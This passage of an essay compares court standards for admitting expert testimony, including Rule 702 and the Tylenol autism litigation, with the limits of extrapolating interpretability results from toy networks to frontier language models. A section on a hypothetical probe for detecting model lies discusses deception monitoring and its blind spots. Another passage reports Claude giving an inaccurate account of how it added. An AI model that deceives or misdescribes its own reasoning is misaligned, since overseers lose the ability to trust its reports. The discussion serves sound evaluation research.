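He then proposed adding a fifth condition to Rule 702, that the witness must not overstate the conclusions. The Justice Department objected that its own guidelines for forensic witnesses would solve the problem and that the committee could monitor the results. "Monitoring and studies are where rule amendments go to die," Capra remarks. Other members feared endless disputes about vocabulary, such as whether an accident expert could testify that a driver's swerve "definitely" caused a crash. Judge Thomas Schroeder suggested the compromise of rewording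 the existing fourth condition so that judges would look directly at the expert's opinion.

A law review article by David Bernstein and Eric Lasker brought the burden of proof into the discussion. They had found that many federal judges were letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly. Capra explains the mistake as a confusion between two standards in Rule 104. Under Rule 104(a), which governs expert evidence, the judge must personally find it more likely than not that a condition is met. Rule 104(b) requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is met. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that an expert's data are sufficient, but accepts that a reasonable jury could find them sufficient. The judge would admit the testimony under Rule 104(b) but exclude it under Rule 104(a).

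The mistake was easy to make because the text of Rule 104(a) contains no standard of proof. The Supreme Court had mentioned the standard in a footnote to *Daubert*, and the committee had mentioned it briefly in a very long note in 2000. *Daubert* also contained language useful to both sides, and lawyers who wanted an expert admitted could quote its reference to the "liberal thrust" of the rules.

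In public comments to the committee, many plaintiffs' lawyers protested that the amendment would end a presumption that expert testimony is reliable. Capra took this as proof that the amendment was needed, because no such presumption had existed. Defence lawyers wanted the committee to list the decisions that had got the law wrong. The committee declined, partly because a judge who calls a defect a matter of weight may already have found, without saying so, that the expert had a sufficient basis.

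### Reliable does not mean correct

In its note to the amendment, which GovInfo prints with the rule, the committee wrote that many courts had wrongly treated the sufficiency of an expert's basis as a question of weight. A judge must first decide whether the basis is more likely than not sufficient. If it is, the jury considers the remaining criticisms. For example, if a judge finds that an expert read enough of the literature, a study she missed affects only how much weight her opinion gets. If she had read only two papers out of fifty, the judge might well exclude her opinion.

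The proponent has to meet the "more likely than not" standard for the support behind an opinion, and the jury decides later whether the opinion is true. If a judge is satisfied that a toxicologist used a sound method on adequate data, the judge must let him testify, even if the other side's expert convinces the judge that the conclusion is probably wrong. The judge would have to exclude an astrologer who happened to name the right chemical, because his method is unsound.

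The proponent also does not have to show perfection. The committee told judges not to "nitpick" an opinion in search of the ideal wording, and it criticised courts that had required experts to help the jury "appreciably" when the rule requires only help. But an expert may not make claims that the data and method do not support. The committee was especially concerned about forensic experts who claim certainty for methods that depend on personal judgment. It advised judges to obtain, where possible, an estimate of the method's error rate from studies of how often the method is accurate.

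The committee insisted that it was only clarifying the law, so it is open to argument how much judges should change their practice. The most prominent recent dispute on this question is Rutledge v. Walgreen, a case about a painkiller.

### Rodents, cells and a 28-day threshold

Hundreds of families sued the makers and sellers of acetaminophen (paracetamol), the active ingredient in Tylenol, claiming that its use during pregnancy had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. Judge Denise Cote excluded all five of the families' original experts on whether the drug can cause these conditions, and dismissed about 550 cases. On July 13, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed her decision in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026). Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that Cote should have admitted three of the experts but had been entitled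 to exclude the other two. The ruling revived more than 500 lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026).

The court did not decide whether acetaminophen causes either condition, and Calabresi noted that no study had established that it does. The families' main expert, the epidemiologist Andrea Baccarelli, used the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations for judging whether a statistical association is causal. The criteria include how strong the association is, whether different studies find it, whether larger doses have larger effects, and whether a biological mechanism is plausible.

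Brandon Pearson, a toxicologist at Columbia University, testified about the mechanism. He relied mainly on preclinical studies, which use animals or cells instead of people. He concluded that acetaminophen can disrupt the developing brain in several ways and offered this as biological support for the link other researchers had observed in people.

The animal results were inconsistent, with the drug increasing a given behaviour in some animals and decreasing it in others. Cote thought Pearson was dismissing this inconsistency as unimportant. Calabresi conceded that it seems odd to treat a less hyperactive rodent as evidence that a drug causes ADHD. But Pearson's claim was that the drug disrupts brain development, and a change in either direction supports that claim. Pearson had also cited published guidance on interpreting animal studies, which accepts that variability can itself be a sign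 of an effect.

Pearson's treatment of studies that found no effect matters because a theory is hard to refute if both more and less activity count as support for it. Of eight studies of nerve damage outside a living animal, five found damage and three did not. He gave a separate reason for discounting each of the three. One had not tested the form the drug takes after the body processes it. Another had exposed rat brain cells on their third day in culture, although such cells do not mature until at least the seventh. The third had used acetaminophen as a supposedly harmless comparison for other chemicals, at a dose too low to do damage.

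Calabresi held that Cote could not treat this as ignoring contrary evidence simply because she disagreed with Pearson's reasons, which were specific enough for another toxicologist to check. Calabresi did not discuss whether Pearson had been equally critical of the five positive studies, or how the animals' doses compared with what pregnant women take, though a jury might care about both. But Pearson used the animal studies to support the modest claim that a mechanism is plausible, whereas Joiner's experts had used mouse studies to help explain one man's cancer.

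Stan Louie, a professor of clinical pharmacy, relied on studies of people, and the court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. He had testified that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days in total during pregnancy doubles the risk of autism and ADHD. He misdescribed all three studies he cited for this claim. Two examined diagnoses of ADHD but not autism, and the third examined related developmental outcomes but not diagnoses of either condition.

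The threshold itself had a deeper problem, because the doubled risk was an average for all the women above it. The researchers had compared women who took no acetaminophen with women who took it for more than 28 or 29 days, which could mean anything from a month to a whole pregnancy, about 280 days. Suppose half the women in the second group took the drug for about 30 days and had 1.2 times the normal risk, while the other half took it for 150 days and had 2.8 times. The average would be 2.0, yet 30 days of use would have raised the risk by only a fifth.

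Louie never explained how he got from the group's average to the risk at 28 days, so Calabresi quoted *Joiner*'s phrase "too great an analytical gap." Breaking down the figures by days of use might have closed the gap.

So the court admitted an inference from rodents but let the trial judge reject one from pregnant women. Louie's data came from the right species, but they could not support a statement about a particular number of days. Researchers with full access to a frontier model could make the same mistake if they measured how often it lies across a mixed set of prompts and then applied the average to one kind of prompt, for which it may be badly wrong.

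### Imperfect studies in combination

Baccarelli's testimony raised the question that had divided the justices in *Joiner*, which was how to treat studies that are each flawed but may be persuasive together. Cote had found limitations in one study after another, but the Second Circuit thought she had often demanded more than epidemiologists demand of each other. She objected, for instance, that none of the studies recorded the doses the women took. Researchers can seldom get exact doses without a controlled experiment, which would be unethical in this case. Other researchers had used days of use as a substitute, as Baccarelli did.

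The two sides also disagreed about genetics. ADHD and autism run in families, so a parent's genes might explain both the painkiller use and the child's condition. Two studies of the same population tested this by comparing siblings. The earlier one still found an association, and the later one did not. Cote accused Baccarelli of cherry-picking because he had treated the two studies differently. But Baccarelli had explained that comparing siblings can hide a real effect, and had doubted that either study did much to answer the genetic question. Calabresi held that an expert may prefer one study to another if he gives a coherent and scientifically plausible reason.

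He also accepted that a flawed study can be part of the evidence if other studies make up for its flaw. One group of researchers had measured acetaminophen in newborns' first stools rather than rely on mothers' memories, and found 2.43 times the normal risk. They had not controlled for genetics, but other studies had. This is close to what Justice Stevens wanted in *Joiner*, except that Baccarelli explained how the studies fitted together and Joiner's experts did not.

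Robert Cabrera, a specialist in birth defects, gave no such explanation, and the court upheld his exclusion. He testified that the evidence met every Bradford Hill criterion but one, without explaining how the criteria were related or how much weight he gave each. A juror who doubted him on one criterion could not tell whether his conclusion still held. In a footnote, Calabresi acknowledged some evidence that scientists do not always consider such weighing necessary, but he let Cote follow earlier court decisions that required it. This is in tension with his treatment of Baccarelli, where scientists' own practice counted heavily against her. The difference may be that Baccarelli gave jurors reasons they could accept or reject, and Cabrera did not.

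### How strict is the amended rule?

Calabresi discussed the 2023 amendment mainly in a footnote. He wrote that judges must take a "hard look" at how experts apply their methods but must not exclude an opinion because they find it unpersuasive. He asked judges to find a middle ground between these principles, which he admitted was "easier said than done".

Lawyers who defend manufacturers were dismayed by the decision. Drug & Device Law's *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026), a post on a defence lawyers' blog, calls it misguided and Cote's ruling thorough. The bloggers think whether a court discusses what the proponent has established often predicts how it will rule. Hollingsworth LLP (2026), a defence firm, announced a brief supporting Tylenol's maker, Kenvue, and complained that the court had bypassed the rigorous evaluation the rule requires. Law360's *Tylenol Maker Seeks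 2nd Circ. Relook In Autism, ADHD Suits* reports that Kenvue and several retailers made a similar complaint when they asked the court to reconsider.

The bloggers' point about the burden has some merit. Calabresi quoted the amended rule accurately, but more than once he faulted Cote for citing no scientific authority for her objections, and Rule 702 does not require a judge to disprove an expert's method. Each time, however, Calabresi also cited researchers outside the litigation who worked the way Baccarelli did, which is the kind of evidence a proponent can use to meet the burden.

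His description of the judge's task is more troubling. He wrote that judges should protect juries from "junk science", meaning testimony outside the bounds of ordinary scientific discussion. But a respectable scientist using a respectable method can still claim too much, and the committee reworded the fourth condition to exclude such claims. The court nevertheless applied the stricter test, at least to Louie, whose qualifications nobody had questioned.

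The ruling's supporters have interests too. The American Association for Justice, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, filed a brief before the decision, *In re Acetaminophen*, that rests on the constitutional right to have a jury decide the facts. Three epidemiologists and four law professors also supported the families, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the companies. *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, a summary by the corporate law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the decision more neutrally as an attempt to limit overzealous gatekeeping. The court refused to rehear the case in October 2026, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*. The cases now return to Cote, who may ask the experts to address studies published since her decision.

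A federal appeals court's rulings bind only the trial courts in its own region, and the appeals court for the West has taken a stricter position. Peter Engilis sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes in Florida for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, blamed Roundup after ruling out other causes, including obesity. Schneider had relied on a fact sheet by an unknown author that listed Engilis as not obese. Under cross-examination, he conceded that he did not know whether Engilis was obese. He then said it didn't matter because, in his clinical experience, obesity does not contribute to this type of cancer, although he knew of published research that had found an association.

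The trial judge excluded Schneider, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025). Judge Morgan Christen wrote that there is "no presumption in favor of admission". Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had referred to a "liberal thrust" towards admitting experts, but she explained that Rule 702 was liberal only compared with the old *Frye* test. *Clearing the Weeds*, from Faegre Drinker, a firm that defends companies in product cases, notes that the same trial judge had once described the Ninth Circuit as unusually tolerant of shaky experts. *Engilis* does not settle whether the amendment made the law stricter. The trial judge had ruled two weeks before the amendment took effect, so the appeals court applied the old text, and Christen added that the result would be the same under the new one.

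Six days later, another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, reached the opposite result in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2025), reversing the exclusion of an expert by two votes to one. Lee Ann Sommerville alleges that a chemical plant in South Charleston, West Virginia, exposed her to ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, and she wants the companies that ran it to pay for medical tests. Her expert, Ranajit Sahu, had modelled the plant's emissions. According to Hollingsworth LLP, the trial judge had found his inputs speculative and unrepresentative of how the plant operated.

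The appeals court held that doubts about an opinion's factual basis "affect the weight and credibility of the witness' assessment, not its admissibility", as the companies quote it in their *Reply in Support of Petition* (2026). On its face, this is the position that the committee had called incorrect, because the quoted sentence doesn't require a court to find the basis sufficient first. On a charitable reading, the majority had already found Sahu's basis sufficient and was discussing only the remaining doubts. Capra's committee had that possibility in mind when it declined to name erring courts. According to Hogan Lovells, another firm with corporate clients, the dissenting judge objected that the majority was blaming the trial judge for doing the gatekeeping that Rule 702 requires.

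Union Carbide and Covestro's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve what the companies, which had lost in the Fourth Circuit, described as a circuit split. By their count, the First and Fourth Circuits always treat an expert's factual basis as a matter of weight, while five other circuits require the judge to find it sufficient first. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by trade associations for chemicals, oil, drugs and medical devices, supported the petition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2026. The denial does not endorse the decision below, but it leaves *Sommerville* binding on trial judges in the Fourth Circuit.

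The judges in *Engilis* and *Rutledge* disagree less than their admirers and critics suggest. Schneider and Louie both failed because they left an essential step unexplained. It is harder to decide what a judge should do when an expert explains the step but the judge finds the explanation weak. Under *Rutledge*, many such disputes go to the jury. *Engilis* doesn't show what the Ninth Circuit would do, because Schneider explained too little to raise the question.

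### One probe, two opinions

Suppose a researcher asks an open-weight model questions that it can answer correctly, and instructs it to lie in response to half of them. She fits a probe to the model's activations and tests it on 1,000 new answers. The probe correctly classifies 95% of them as honest answers or lies. She could offer this result in court to support either of two opinions.

The modest opinion is that a language model's internal state can differ when it lies, in a way that a simple probe can detect. Evidence from one model is enough to support this. The proponent would have to show that the probe detects the lie and not merely the instruction to lie, which was in the prompt. If the researcher also claims that the model uses this state when it lies, she needs a steering experiment. If other researchers looked for the same thing and failed to find it, she should explain why, as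 Pearson did. The opinion must also help the jury with a question in the case. It might do so if a company argued that nobody could have monitored its model for lies, but it would not show whether that model had lied.

To support the ambitious opinion that "this frontier model does not deceive", the proponent has to show that the method works on that model, preferably by fitting a probe to it and measuring how many known lies the probe misses. The test also has to cover the kind of deception at issue, which may be a concealed omission rather than a false answer.

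Even then, the opinion that the frontier model "does not deceive" goes too far. If the tests establish that the new probe catches 80% of the model's lies, and the probe flags none of 1,000 answers sampled from ordinary use, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4 in 1,000 such answers are lies. The proponent would have to show only that the researcher's data and method reliably support this figure, not that it is correct, and the other side's expert could dispute it in front of the jury. But a sample of this size cannot support the claim that the model does not deceive, so under the reworded fourth condition a judge should exclude that opinion even if the researcher carried out every test properly.

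The narrower figure can also mislead in the way Louie's did. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers came from tasks in which the model used tools, the model could still lie in about 7% of such tasks even though the probe flagged none of the 50. That estimate assumes the probe catches lies in those tasks as often as it does elsewhere. To testify about those tasks, the researcher would have to sample more of them and test the probe on them separately.

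## Modular addition: from a one-layer network to language models

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 when the modulus is 12. In general, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by the modulus. A tiny network can learn this task perfectly, and researchers can check an explanation of the network against every possible question. They have since looked for the tiny network's mechanism in other small networks, in open-weight language models and in one of Anthropic's commercial models, which makes modular addition a good test of whether results from a toy model extend to a large one.

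In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network saw 30% of them in training. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorising the training questions could not have given the network the answers to the others, so it must have learned some method of adding.

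### How the one-layer network adds

The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. For a number a, its activations contain cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

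It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. For their sum, the identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with those values is 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

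The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could make the network pick one of them instead. Adding up the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. If the network also uses k = 5, the correct answer's total rises to 2, its neighbours' totals fall to 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers (0 and 4) reach only 1. Nanda's network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

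The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores. Nanda and his colleagues also tested it by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network considerably worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons, the simple units that process the numbers after attention, with formulas made of sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change.

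Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network thoroughly, but they did not claim that neural networks in general add this way. They cautioned that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks, and that their analysis of one small network had required a lot of manual work.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other small networks already cast doubt on the general conclusion. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and looked for it in networks that add modulo 59. Some were ordinary one-layer transformers. Others had attention fixed to give every token the same weight, whatever the input. Both designs usually placed the numbers on circles, but fixed attention cannot do the multiplication that the Clock requires, and the networks with fixed attention appeared to average the two positions instead.

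On a 12-hour clock, nine and five add up to two, and their midpoint lies towards seven o'clock. So does the midpoint of eight and six, which also add up to two. The midpoint of twelve and two lies directly opposite, towards one o'clock. Every pair that adds up to two has its midpoint on the line through one and seven, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and his colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

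The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, but the sums modulo 12 are 0 and 2. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so a Pizza network should be less confident when its inputs are far apart on the circle. In the Clock algorithm, the distance between the inputs doesn't affect confidence.

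This gave the researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in a fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula explained about 75%. That network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The ordinary transformer was 100% accurate with three circles.

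Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Among one-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly, only 34% met Zhong's criterion for representing numbers on circles. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 10%, 12% and 6%. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and his colleagues left the explanation of these networks to future work. The criterion was strict and most of the networks had partly fixed attention, so ordinary transformers may use circles more often. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) goes too far when it cites Zhong's paper, among others, for the claim that circular structure is a "robust empirical regularity".

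Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, varied the task instead. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as turning a clock hand or rearranging five objects. They trained two kinds of network to combine operations within a group, using seven groups and four random starting points for each. They proposed that the networks represent each operation as a matrix, multiply the matrices and compare the product with every possible answer. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the one Nanda had found.

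Their tests were again strong. In a network that combined rearrangements of five objects, removing the product of its main set of matrices raised the error from almost zero to above that of random guessing. All the networks appeared to use the same general method, but which sets of matrices each one used, and how many, depended on its random starting point. Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality and concluded that studying a single network is not enough to understand how others behave.

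Even weak universality is in dispute. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Dashiell Stander and others later studied networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Researchers can show that a network needs a component by removing it, but they may still disagree about what the component computes.

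### One algorithm or several

McCracken and his colleagues argue that the different accounts of modular addition describe versions of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, 12 = 3 × 4, and 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The sum modulo 12 must therefore be 2, because no other number from 0 to 11 leaves both remainders.

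A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 cannot be broken up in this way, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers near one another on its own circle. One neuron narrows down the answer only roughly, but neurons with different circles together identify it. The researchers tested this by replacing neurons with fitted waves in transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers. The networks remained perfectly accurate in a wide range of settings. The deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first layer.

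This unified account leaves out detail. McCracken and his colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write in several ways, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute its parts very differently. A researcher who knows only that a network belongs to this family could predict that it combines several rough answers, but not how it obtains any of them. The Parlodel plaintiffs had a similar problem when they tried to infer bromocriptine's effects from the family of drugs it belongs to.

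In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, many of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) soon made a stronger claim, concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one a supposed Clock and the other a Pizza, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs. In both networks the inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, whereas a Clock would have produced a circle. They then compared 703 trained networks of four designs and found those with ordinary and fixed attention almost indistinguishable.

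Much of Nanda's analysis is unaffected. The five frequencies still matter, and the neurons' outputs still contain waves in a + b. The dispute is about how the network gets from the separate numbers to those waves, in particular whether attention combines the angles before the neurons receive them. That step makes the algorithm a Clock, and researchers still disagreed about it nearly three years after Nanda's paper, in networks small enough to examine completely. Anyone who reasons from the Clock to a frontier model therefore starts from an uncertain premise.

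An apparent difference between algorithms can also come from the method of analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network multiplies by adding on a clock. Earlier researchers had thought that networks multiply differently from how they add, because multiplication seemed to involve every frequency. The paper traces this impression to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 3² leaves a remainder of 2, 3³ leaves 6 and 3⁵ leaves 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can therefore add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. Arranging the numbers by exponent left only a few frequencies, which revealed that the network was adding.

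Other papers extend the periodic part of the result. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves, combined through trigonometric identities, in an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task had a neuron whose activity closely matched the theoretical wave for frequency 11. In theoretical work, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that every neuron in a two-layer network settles on a single frequency, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how training produces such patterns.

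So periodic representations appear in many other small networks, but not all, and the full Clock algorithm may not describe even the network in which Nanda found it. All these models had learned little besides arithmetic.

### Numbers on a helix

A language model learns to add from general text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three open models with six to eight billion parameters represent numbers both on a line and on circles, although a line could be enough for ordinary addition, which does not wrap around (60 + 70 is 130). They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

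The models represented a number as a combination of its position on a line and its angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix, since a point that circles while moving along a line traces a spiral. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same angle, so that circle represents the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even. These periods suit decimal notation, unlike the toy network's frequencies, which are largely a matter of chance. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly from the data and partly because it suits decimal notation.

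To check that GPT-J relies on the helix, they used activation patching on sums in which they had changed the first number. Restoring all of the original number's activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, and restoring only the part that fits the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Using a smooth curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not affect the answer, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

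The researchers also followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the test sums. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

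Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence does not establish their conclusion that all three models use the Clock algorithm. They could not isolate the step in which the model combines the angles of a and b, which is what distinguishes the Clock from the alternatives. A Pizza circuit, or a store of memorized sums, could also start with helices for two numbers and end with a helix for their total. They acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, by far the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

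The helix also doesn't explain all of GPT-J's arithmetic. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, it restored less of the answer than a general-purpose summary of the activations that doesn't assume circular structure. There is good causal evidence that language models use a periodic representation for addition, as the toy network does, but the algorithm remains a hypothesis.

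### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They found that all four models rely on many neurons that each apply a simple rule, rather than on a single algorithm. The combined effect of these neurons usually favours the right answer. When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Several of these neurons raise the score of the correct answer, 158.

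Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 most important neurons in Llama3-8B for each of the four basic arithmetic operations and could assign 91% of them to at least one rule. They then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and generally fell less on problems where it did not. Removing neurons chosen for each problem did more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

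The researchers saw no clear reason to think that algorithms from toy models extend to general-purpose language models. But they had defined the rules themselves after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as matching a rule if the overlap was more than 60%, so another team might have sorted the same neurons differently.

The two accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule about last digits, and its activity is also a wave with a period of 10. The experiments also differed. Kantamneni and Tegmark used small sums with extra instructions in the prompt, while Nikankin and colleagues used bare problems in all four operations with numbers up to about 1,000. The findings also seem to have depended on what each team chose to look for. Mahale's experiment on GPT-2 small similarly showed how much a claimed circuit can depend on researchers'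 settings.

There is still disagreement about whether a single procedure organises the neurons, and neither study settles it. A single procedure's behaviour on one sum should reveal how it handles others, but a collection of rules may cover some sums and not others, so a researcher who has explained a hundred sums may be wrong about the next. The imperfect accuracy of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B fits a collection of rules well, but a noisy version of a single procedure would also make mistakes.

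### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released in October 2024, performs several tasks, including addition. The researchers used attribution graphs, a method from *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. An attribution graph partially traces the steps between one prompt and the model's answer.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. The last-digit path contains features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) that behave like entries in a table. One of them responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and favours answers that end in 5. Together with an estimate in the nineties, this gives 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying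 the one, which does not match what the researchers saw inside it.

The last-digit path partly resembles the toy network because it treats 6, 16 and 36 alike, as a circle with a period of 10 does. But its table needs a separate entry for each pair of digits, while the Clock uses the same rotation for every pair. The rough estimate resembles the neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to a range of results. Haiku's addition is therefore closer to Nikankin's account than to the Clock, although an attribution graph describes only one prompt and may miss parts of the calculation.

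### Two opinions about a frontier model

An expert who had only Nanda's paper could testify, at most, that a transformer can learn to add using periodic representations, so a frontier model might do so too. That is a good reason to look for periodic representations in the frontier model's activations. It does not show that they are more likely than not to be there, because the toy network never processed text and its task did not require it to represent decimal digits.

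With the whole series of studies, an expert could go further and say that a frontier model answering a short sum directly probably represents the numbers partly through periodic features linked to decimal digits, and uses those features to find the answer. Causal tests in GPT-J support this directly, and the similar representations in the other open models and the last-digit features in Haiku are consistent with it. There is also reason to expect the pattern in other models, because any model that learns from decimal text can make use of the last digit.

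The expert would have to state the limits of this opinion. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, studied models that read a short number as a single token, and both teams warn that a model that reads each digit separately may work differently. Current frontier models can also write out the steps of a calculation or run a program, and none of these studies examined addition done by either method.

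The series does not support the opinion that a frontier model adds with the Clock algorithm. When Nanda's paper was the only evidence, a critic could have objected that nobody had checked any language model. Researchers have since checked several, and they found that the one closest to a frontier model adds by using an estimate of the sum and a table of last digits.

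## Induction heads and the indirect-object circuit: from small models to large ones

Induction heads and the indirect-object circuit are a fairer test of extrapolation than the modular-addition networks, which were not trained on text. Researchers found both in models that had learned from text, then looked for them in larger models. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

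### How an induction head works

Suppose a model reads the tokens "plum seven chair plum" and has to predict the next one. If the pattern repeats, the next token is "seven". The model can make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward, so the activations at "seven" record that "plum" came before it. When the model reaches the second "plum", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query for tokens that followed an earlier "plum", and this query matches the key at "seven". If that match has a scaled score of 4 and the other three tokens score 0, the softmax gives "seven" 95% of the attention. The head then copies "seven" to the current position, which raises the score of "seven" as the next token. A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because no earlier head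 has recorded which token came before.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head had to attend to the token that had followed the current one the first time, and raise that token's score. Because the tokens were random, a model could not complete the sequence from its general knowledge of language.

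The definition doesn't specify how a head does this. In GPT-2, the team saw evidence of a different mechanism: an earlier head finds the first "plum" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. Finding induction heads in two models therefore doesn't establish that the heads work the same way in both.

### Evidence graded by model size

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In every model with more than one layer, the difference settled at roughly 0.4, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at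 the 50th. The team hypothesized that induction heads account for most of this improvement, even in large models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved sharply, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models also began to make the mistakes one would expect from induction heads. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" before the first mention of "Mrs Potter", and the models were worse at predicting "Potter" after this stretch of training than before it.

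Two kinds of intervention supported the hypothesis. One-layer models normally developed no induction heads and little in-context learning, but in-context learning emerged when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could match a token's predecessor. In small models with attention heads but no neurons, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

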